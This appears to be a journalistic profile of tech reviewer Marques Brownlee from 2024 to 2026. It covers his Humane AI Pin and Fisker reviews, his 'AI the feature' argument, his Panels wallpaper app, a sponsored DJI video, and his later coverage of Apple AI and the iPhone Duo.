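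He treats this kind of agreement as a sign of honest reviewing. It is a slightly weaker sign when reviewers compare notes before they publish, because they may influence each other's opinions. But comparing notes could not make their pins overheat, and the faults appearing in separate devices matters more than the similar verdicts.

Sam Sheffer, Humane's head of new media, publicly called Brownlee's review honest and its criticisms "fair and valid", which is evidence against the idea that Brownlee had treated the company unjustly. Humane had cut 4% of its staff in January, before anyone reviewed the pin, which shows some strain but is too small a cut to show that the company was already failing. Investors had valued Humane at $850 million before it released a product, according to The Hustle's *Unpacking an honest, but not very nice, review*.

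In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, about half of what investors had put into the company. Humane shut down the pins at the end of that month. Brownlee's review probably reduced Humane's sales somewhat, but nearly every other major reviewer also warned people against the pin, so a kinder video from him would probably not have changed the outcome.

Fisker, an electric car maker, is a harder case because its share price fell soon after Brownlee's review. In February 2024 he reviewed its Ocean SUV on Auto Focus under the title "This Is the Worst Car I've Ever Reviewed". He had tried 40 or 50 cars in the previous few years, and this was the first he couldn't wait to stop driving. He found bugs, missing features and safety problems. The video had 5.7 million views by June, when Fisker filed for bankruptcy protection.

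People online blamed Brownlee, who replied that Fisker had been "doomed long before any of my videos". Roytburg and Chapman (2024), in *YouTube star Marques Brownlee says people shouldn't blame him for Fisker going bankrupt*, wrote that the video sent the stock plunging, but reported that the New York Stock Exchange had warned Fisker early that year because its shares had fallen below a dollar. Brownlee thought the warning came just before his video. The exchange sends such warnings only after the price has stayed low for a run of trading days, so if he is right, the shares had lost most of their value before the video came out.

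The business had other weaknesses. The New York Sun pointed out that Fisker had no dealer network and paid another company to build its cars, so it had little to borrow against when the cars did not sell. Growth in US electric car sales had also slowed, to 3.3% in the first three months of 2024 from 47% a year earlier.

The New York Sun's reviewer disliked the Ocean less than Brownlee did, and thought it was a fundamentally good car with flawed software. Some buyers might otherwise have accepted the flaws, so Brownlee's verdict may have mattered more to Fisker than to Humane. The fall in Fisker's share price does not show whether it did, because investors were reacting to the stock exchange's warning at about the same time.

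### AI as a product and as a feature

In June 2024, after Apple announced Apple Intelligence, Brownlee tried to give a more general explanation of why the two gadgets had failed. His video essay "AI the Product vs AI the Feature" took its central idea from a Wired podcast, whose hosts had said that Apple's event proved AI was a feature and not a product. The distinction is older than the podcast. Daring Fireball's *WWDC 2024* (2024) retells a story in which Steve Jobs, while trying to buy the file-storage service Dropbox in 2009, told its founders that they had built "a feature, not a product".

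Brownlee's main example was Clubhouse, an app for live audio conversations that became extremely popular during the pandemic. Within a year or two, Spotify, Discord, Slack and Twitter had all added live audio to apps people already used, and Clubhouse's popularity declined.

Brownlee saw the AI Pin and the R1 as attempts to sell AI as a product. Apple had instead added it to software its customers already had. They could summarize, proofread or change the tone of their writing in almost any app. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would understand more context, and users could generate pictures and emojis on the device.

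According to the transcript on VoiceTube, Brownlee thought the Humane and Rabbit gadgets would have been "kind of doomed from the start" even if they had worked well, because neither company could also reproduce everything else a smartphone does. This argument goes further than his reviews, which had judged the devices on their faults.

He raised two problems with the argument himself. First, the companies that copied Clubhouse had shut it out, but Apple was building ChatGPT into its system alongside Apple's own models, which would bring ChatGPT more users. Second, the original product sometimes wins. Instagram and YouTube copied TikTok's endless feed of short vertical videos, but he thought TikTok's version was still the most popular. He left the question open, though he expected more people to use AI as a feature in the long run.

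The argument is more convincing about gadgets than about AI in general. Brownlee also counted the ChatGPT website as AI sold as a product, but a website does not have to replace anyone's phone because it runs on the one they already have.

### Brownlee's videos as training data

By 2024 Brownlee was also using AI in his own work to help edit thumbnails, brainstorm video ideas and find alliterations for titles. He told Stratechery that it had not replaced anyone on his team but had cut the time some jobs took. For example, removing something from a picture and filling the gap convincingly could now be done with a button in Photoshop.

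Meanwhile, technology companies had been training AI models on YouTube videos, including Brownlee's. *Time* reported that they had taken the material against the site's terms of service. OpenAI repeatedly declined to say whether it had trained Sora on YouTube videos. Brownlee told the magazine that he felt he was "donating this material against my will", but that part of him had accepted it years earlier.

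Brownlee would like AI developers to pay creators roughly the way YouTube shares its advertising income. YouTube can divide the money by how often people watch each video, but there is no equally simple way to work out how much any one video contributed to the output of a model trained on millions of them.

Those comments appeared on 5 September 2024, when *Time* named Brownlee to the TIME100 AI, its list of the most influential people in the field. The magazine praised him for not getting swept up in the hype and cited his reviews of the AI Pin and the R1. The blog lmnt.me pointed out that *Time* had put the AI Pin on its list of the 200 best inventions of 2023 before Humane released it.

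## Brownlee's own products, questions of influence and later AI coverage, late 2024 to 2026

Brownlee was already selling products as well as reviewing them when *Time* put him on its AI list. In April 2023, he and the footwear company Atoms released a high-top sneaker called the 251, named after the length of his first video, 2 minutes and 51 seconds. In February 2024, he joined Ridge, which makes wallets and other everyday accessories, as a board member and chief creative partner. Neither venture was closely related to the phones he reviews, but his next product was a phone app.

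### Panels

Viewers had asked for years where Brownlee got the wallpapers on the phones in his videos. In September 2024 he responded by launching Panels, a wallpaper app for iPhones and Android phones. He announced it in his annual iPhone review, which is usually one of his most-watched videos. Full access cost $12 a month or $50 a year. Nonpaying users could download lower-resolution wallpapers by watching an ad for each one. Artists received half the profits, according to Tubefilter's *Marques Brownlee’s first app isn’t getting a warm welcome* (2024).

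Most comments were hostile, and many were about the price. Gruber (2024), who writes the blog Daring Fireball, thought Wallaroo, a wallpaper app that cost $20 a year, was far better. He could imagine a wallpaper app worth $50, but not one that showed video ads and asked to track users across other apps. Tubefilter quoted Brownlee's own advice to "never try to charge for something that was already free".

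Panels also let artists use AI to make their wallpapers. Brownlee said it was up to users to decide "how much you value the human touch". His position was awkward because *Time* had quoted him earlier that month complaining that AI companies were using his videos against his will, and image generators learn from other people's pictures in much the same way.

Several commenters brought up Humane, and they had a point about consistency, even if some simply enjoyed seeing a critic get a bad review. In his review of Humane's AI Pin, Brownlee had told viewers never to buy a product for its promised updates, yet he launched Panels by saying that "much more" was coming and that he had "some pretty big plans for this thing". By his own rule, buyers should have ignored those plans and considered only whether the wallpapers were worth $50 that day.

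He replied quickly, writing on 24 September that the app would never ask for people's location or internet history. He said the data disclosures in the app stores were too broad and largely followed what advertising networks suggest. He promised to correct them and show fewer ads, but on price he said only that he would try to make the paid version worth the money.

In a video on 11 October, Brownlee went further and said that Panels should have been a free app first. Users could now download pictures in 1080p, a standard high-definition size, without watching ads, and could watch an ad to get a sharper version. People who only wanted sharp wallpapers without ads could subscribe for $2 a month instead of $12. The app would also change how it labeled pictures made or altered with AI, according to Android Authority's *Here's what MKBHD is changing to fix his Panels wallpaper app* (2024). The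 $12 subscription remained for people who wanted every artist's collection, which is why some later reports said that the price had not changed.

At the start of December 2025, Brownlee announced that Panels would close at the end of the month. "We made mistakes," he said in a video TechSpot quoted, adding that "we weren't able to turn it into the vision I had". According to the app's website, Panels was closing because its development team had changed earlier that year and Brownlee's company had not found the right people to take over. Subscribers would get refunds for the unused part of their subscriptions and could keep the wallpapers they had downloaded. Android Authority's *MKBHD's Panels wallpaper app is shutting down, here's what's next* (2025) reported that Brownlee would also publish the code for others to use.

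Money may have mattered as well. Brownlee's name drew many people to the app, but few paid for it. Panels had reached the top of the photo category in both app stores at launch, and people had downloaded more than two million wallpapers. The analytics company Appfigures, cited by Gizmodo, estimated about 900,000 app downloads but only $95,000 in purchases, or about 11 cents per download. That total would equal 1,900 subscriptions at $50 each. The estimate excludes advertising revenue, but $95,000 over 15 months would not pay for much of a development team.

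### A video paid for by DJI

On 11 November 2024, a month after promising to fix Panels, Brownlee published "How My Video Gear is Changing". DJI, a Chinese maker of drones and cameras, had sponsored the entire video, which featured the company's Osmo Action 5 Pro camera. Viewers complained that the title suggested a personal account of his equipment, and one quoted by TechSpot called the video "literally just a 10-minute advertisement".

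The video also included a few seconds of Brownlee driving a Lamborghini at 96 mph on a road with a 35 mph limit, past a sign warning of children. He cut the clip the next day and wrote under the video that it "obviously added nothing". About an hour later he apologized at more length on X. He called his driving "absolutely inexcusable and dangerous" and promised "never to do anything close to that stupid again" (Glaze, *MKBHD apologizes after speeding 96 mph on 35 mph road*).

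Some viewers accused him of trying to hide the evidence. The accusation seems unfair, since he publicly described the clip and acknowledged that copies would stay online. He said he removed it because leaving it in might make the driving seem acceptable.

The clip's presence in a finished video is harder to explain. Brownlee works with other editors, and sponsors normally see a video before it comes out, so several people had probably watched him speeding and let it through. His answer on the sponsorship was also much less detailed than his apology for the driving. He wrote, "I hear all your feedback on sponsored videos, too," but didn't say whether he would make another one.

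### Size and influence

TechSpot later wrote that Brownlee had lost "a lot of fans" over Panels, but his main channel kept gaining subscribers, though more slowly. It had over 19 million in November 2024 and gained at most about 85,000 a month from then until October 2026, compared with at least 150,000 a month over the previous five years. The controversies may have contributed to the slowdown, but a channel that already reaches most people interested in phones would probably slow down anyway.

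The technology channels Unbox Therapy, which is Canadian, and Technical Guruji, which is mainly in Hindi, both have more subscribers than Brownlee's, and the British channel Mrwhosetheboss is of a similar size. Yet the host of the podcast Cortex introduced Brownlee in December 2025 by saying that nobody in consumer technology was more influential. If that is right, his influence must come from something other than his number of subscribers.

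One sign of Brownlee's influence is that people will wait for his reviews. In the Cortex interview *Marques Brownlee (MKBHD) – State of the Workflow*, he said that Apple is the last big phone company that does not brief reviewers before it announces a product. He usually gets a new iPhone only four or five days before the embargo ends, about half the time he needs. So he publishes his first impressions when everyone else publishes a review, and his own review several days later. He called it a "privileged position" not to feel as much pressure to be first.

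He still competes for attention on launch day. If he expects 50 videos about a Samsung phone to appear at exactly 6:00, he posts his at 6:02 so it appears above the others in subscribers' feeds. He also tries to guess what other reviewers will say and chooses a title that will make sense beside theirs. He described another strategy, negativity, in which a reviewer looks for the fatal flaw in a phone everyone expects to be good. Brownlee rarely does that with phones, though his two best-known titles of 2024 both contained the word "worst".

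Asked whether he thinks about his influence, Brownlee said, "Not too much, really." He mostly notices it when he points out an unusual use for a product, or finds that something is a bad deal, and other reviewers start to mention it too. His influence is considerable and his answer understates it, since a viewer who checks his verdict against other reviews may be hearing some of his opinions again.

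The argument over the Humane AI Pin had also made him think more about what a bad review does, though his view of how reviews affect companies had barely changed. He told Cortex that some critics thought he should be more open-minded about new inventions, while others thought he had been too gentle with what they considered a cash grab and that even a negative video gave the device publicity.

### Judging for the buyer

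Brownlee described one of his main skills as working out who will buy a product and then using it as that person would. With a $160 Moto G phone, for example, he would not spend long measuring frame rates in games or comparing fine details in photos, because its buyers do not care about those things. Only early adopters were likely to buy the AI Pin, so he tested everything it could do and tried to recreate the scenes from its commercial in his own life.

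For the same reason, his videos contain few charts. He would rather say that a phone still had 97% of its battery after an hour's use, as the OnePlus 15 did, than report that it lasted 25 minutes longer than a rival in a test. He thinks many battery tests are flawed, and that most viewers only want to know whether the battery is good. A buyer choosing between two good phones might still find the 25-minute figure useful.

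Reviewing this way is sensible, but it depends on guessing correctly what the buyer wants. Brownlee can guess wrong, as he did with Panels, when he knew that his viewers wanted his wallpapers but misjudged what they would put up with to get them.

Brownlee has not properly attended CES, the trade show that led him to hire his first employee, since 2020, because too many people there recognize him. He told Cortex about an idea for going back in movie makeup as "a totally different human". He would visit a company's booth once in disguise and once as himself, ask the same person the same questions, and compare the answers. He expects they would differ, since public-relations staff talk to him knowing that their words "might go on Twitter in five minutes". He had not yet planned the video, which would measure a difference that reviewers usually have to guess at.

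Companies also control some of what Brownlee can show. Apple does not let reviewers reveal that they have a product before its embargo ends. He once published a phone review in which a small icon showed that he was playing music on an unreleased speaker, which he thought was a HomePod mini. Apple asked him by email to remove it, and he did. He had agreed to this limit on timing, and it is not evidence that Apple influences his verdicts.

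### A team of 17

In the Cortex interview, Brownlee put his team at about 17 people, two more than in June 2024. The newest member was a head of production, who keeps track of what everyone is working on. Before that hire, if he wanted to film something at short notice, he had to walk around asking who was free to operate a camera.

Brownlee and another editor take turns editing the main channel's videos, which come out once or twice a week. A 12-minute review takes 45 to 60 minutes of talking to the camera. In 2025 he began having a colleague in the room to follow the script and stop him if he says a number wrong. He said he made the change to be more accurate, not because of any particular mistake. It took him some time to get used to having one person watch him.

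He also publishes YouTube Shorts, the site's brief vertical videos, but said they barely affect the business. The other channels are much smaller than the main one. In October 2026, Auto Focus had 1.23 million subscribers, The Studio had 1.1 million, and Waveform had about 512,000.

### Apple's missing Siri

In June 2024 Brownlee had used Apple Intelligence as his example of AI as a feature, but part of it did not yet exist. In March 2025 Apple said its improved Siri would take longer than planned and arrive "in the coming year". It also withdrew a 2024 advertisement promoting the new abilities, as Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported.

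Later that month Brownlee published a 17-minute video on the delay, *Apple's AI Crisis* (2025). He introduced it by writing that the delays were "either no big deal or a cause for concern, depending on who you are", and called its longest chapter "It's Not Real". Both reactions fit his idea of AI as a feature. The delay took nothing from someone who had bought an iPhone for its camera, but anyone who bought one because of the advertisement had paid for software Apple had not finished.

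The delay also weakens the comparison he made in 2024, because he had judged Humane and Rabbit on devices he could test but Apple partly on a presentation. His general argument could still be right, since an iPhone remains useful without a better Siri, while the AI Pin was useless without its assistant. But by his own rule, he should have given the improved Siri no credit until Apple released it.

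Brownlee was still waiting for a better Siri in June 2026, when he listed ten products he wanted Apple to make. A car came first, and a Siri "that's actually good" came seventh, between a home hub with a screen and a MacBook with a cellular connection (Christoffel, 2026, *MKBHD names top 10 new products he wants Apple to make next*). The following month he debated himself about Apple's position in a video called "Apple vs The AI Race!".

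### Glasses, tests and a folding phone

Brownlee was more enthusiastic about smart glasses, which he put fourth on his list for Apple. In September 2025 he interrupted his iPhone coverage to make a video about a pair from Meta that he had tried. He was "really into" them but expected the video to fail because it was competing with the iPhone. It ranked last among his ten most recent videos at first but was third by the next morning. By the time of the Cortex interview, he thought it had seven or eight million views. He took this as a reason to trust his own interest when choosing subjects.

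Brownlee was also using an AI browser. He told Cortex that he had switched from Arc to Dia, which is made by the same company, but said he could easily go back to Chrome.

Brownlee does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation or on the wider risks of advanced AI.

In the fall of 2026, Brownlee discussed YouTube's coming A/B tests for videos in "Dear YouTube!", according to Top Five Tech's *YouTube’s A/B Problem, Zuck on Muse and Glasses, Bill Gates on AI* (2026). An A/B test shows different versions to different people, as YouTube already did with thumbnails. Testing the videos themselves would be a bigger step for a reviewer, because two people could watch what they thought was the same review and hear different things.

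On 21 October 2026 he reviewed the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone and another item from his June list. The review ran for about 29 minutes, more than twice the length he had told Cortex was typical. He called it "First Generation Fun!", and MacDailyNews' *MKBHD's iPhone Duo review* (2026) summed up his verdict as fun "with clear trade-offs".
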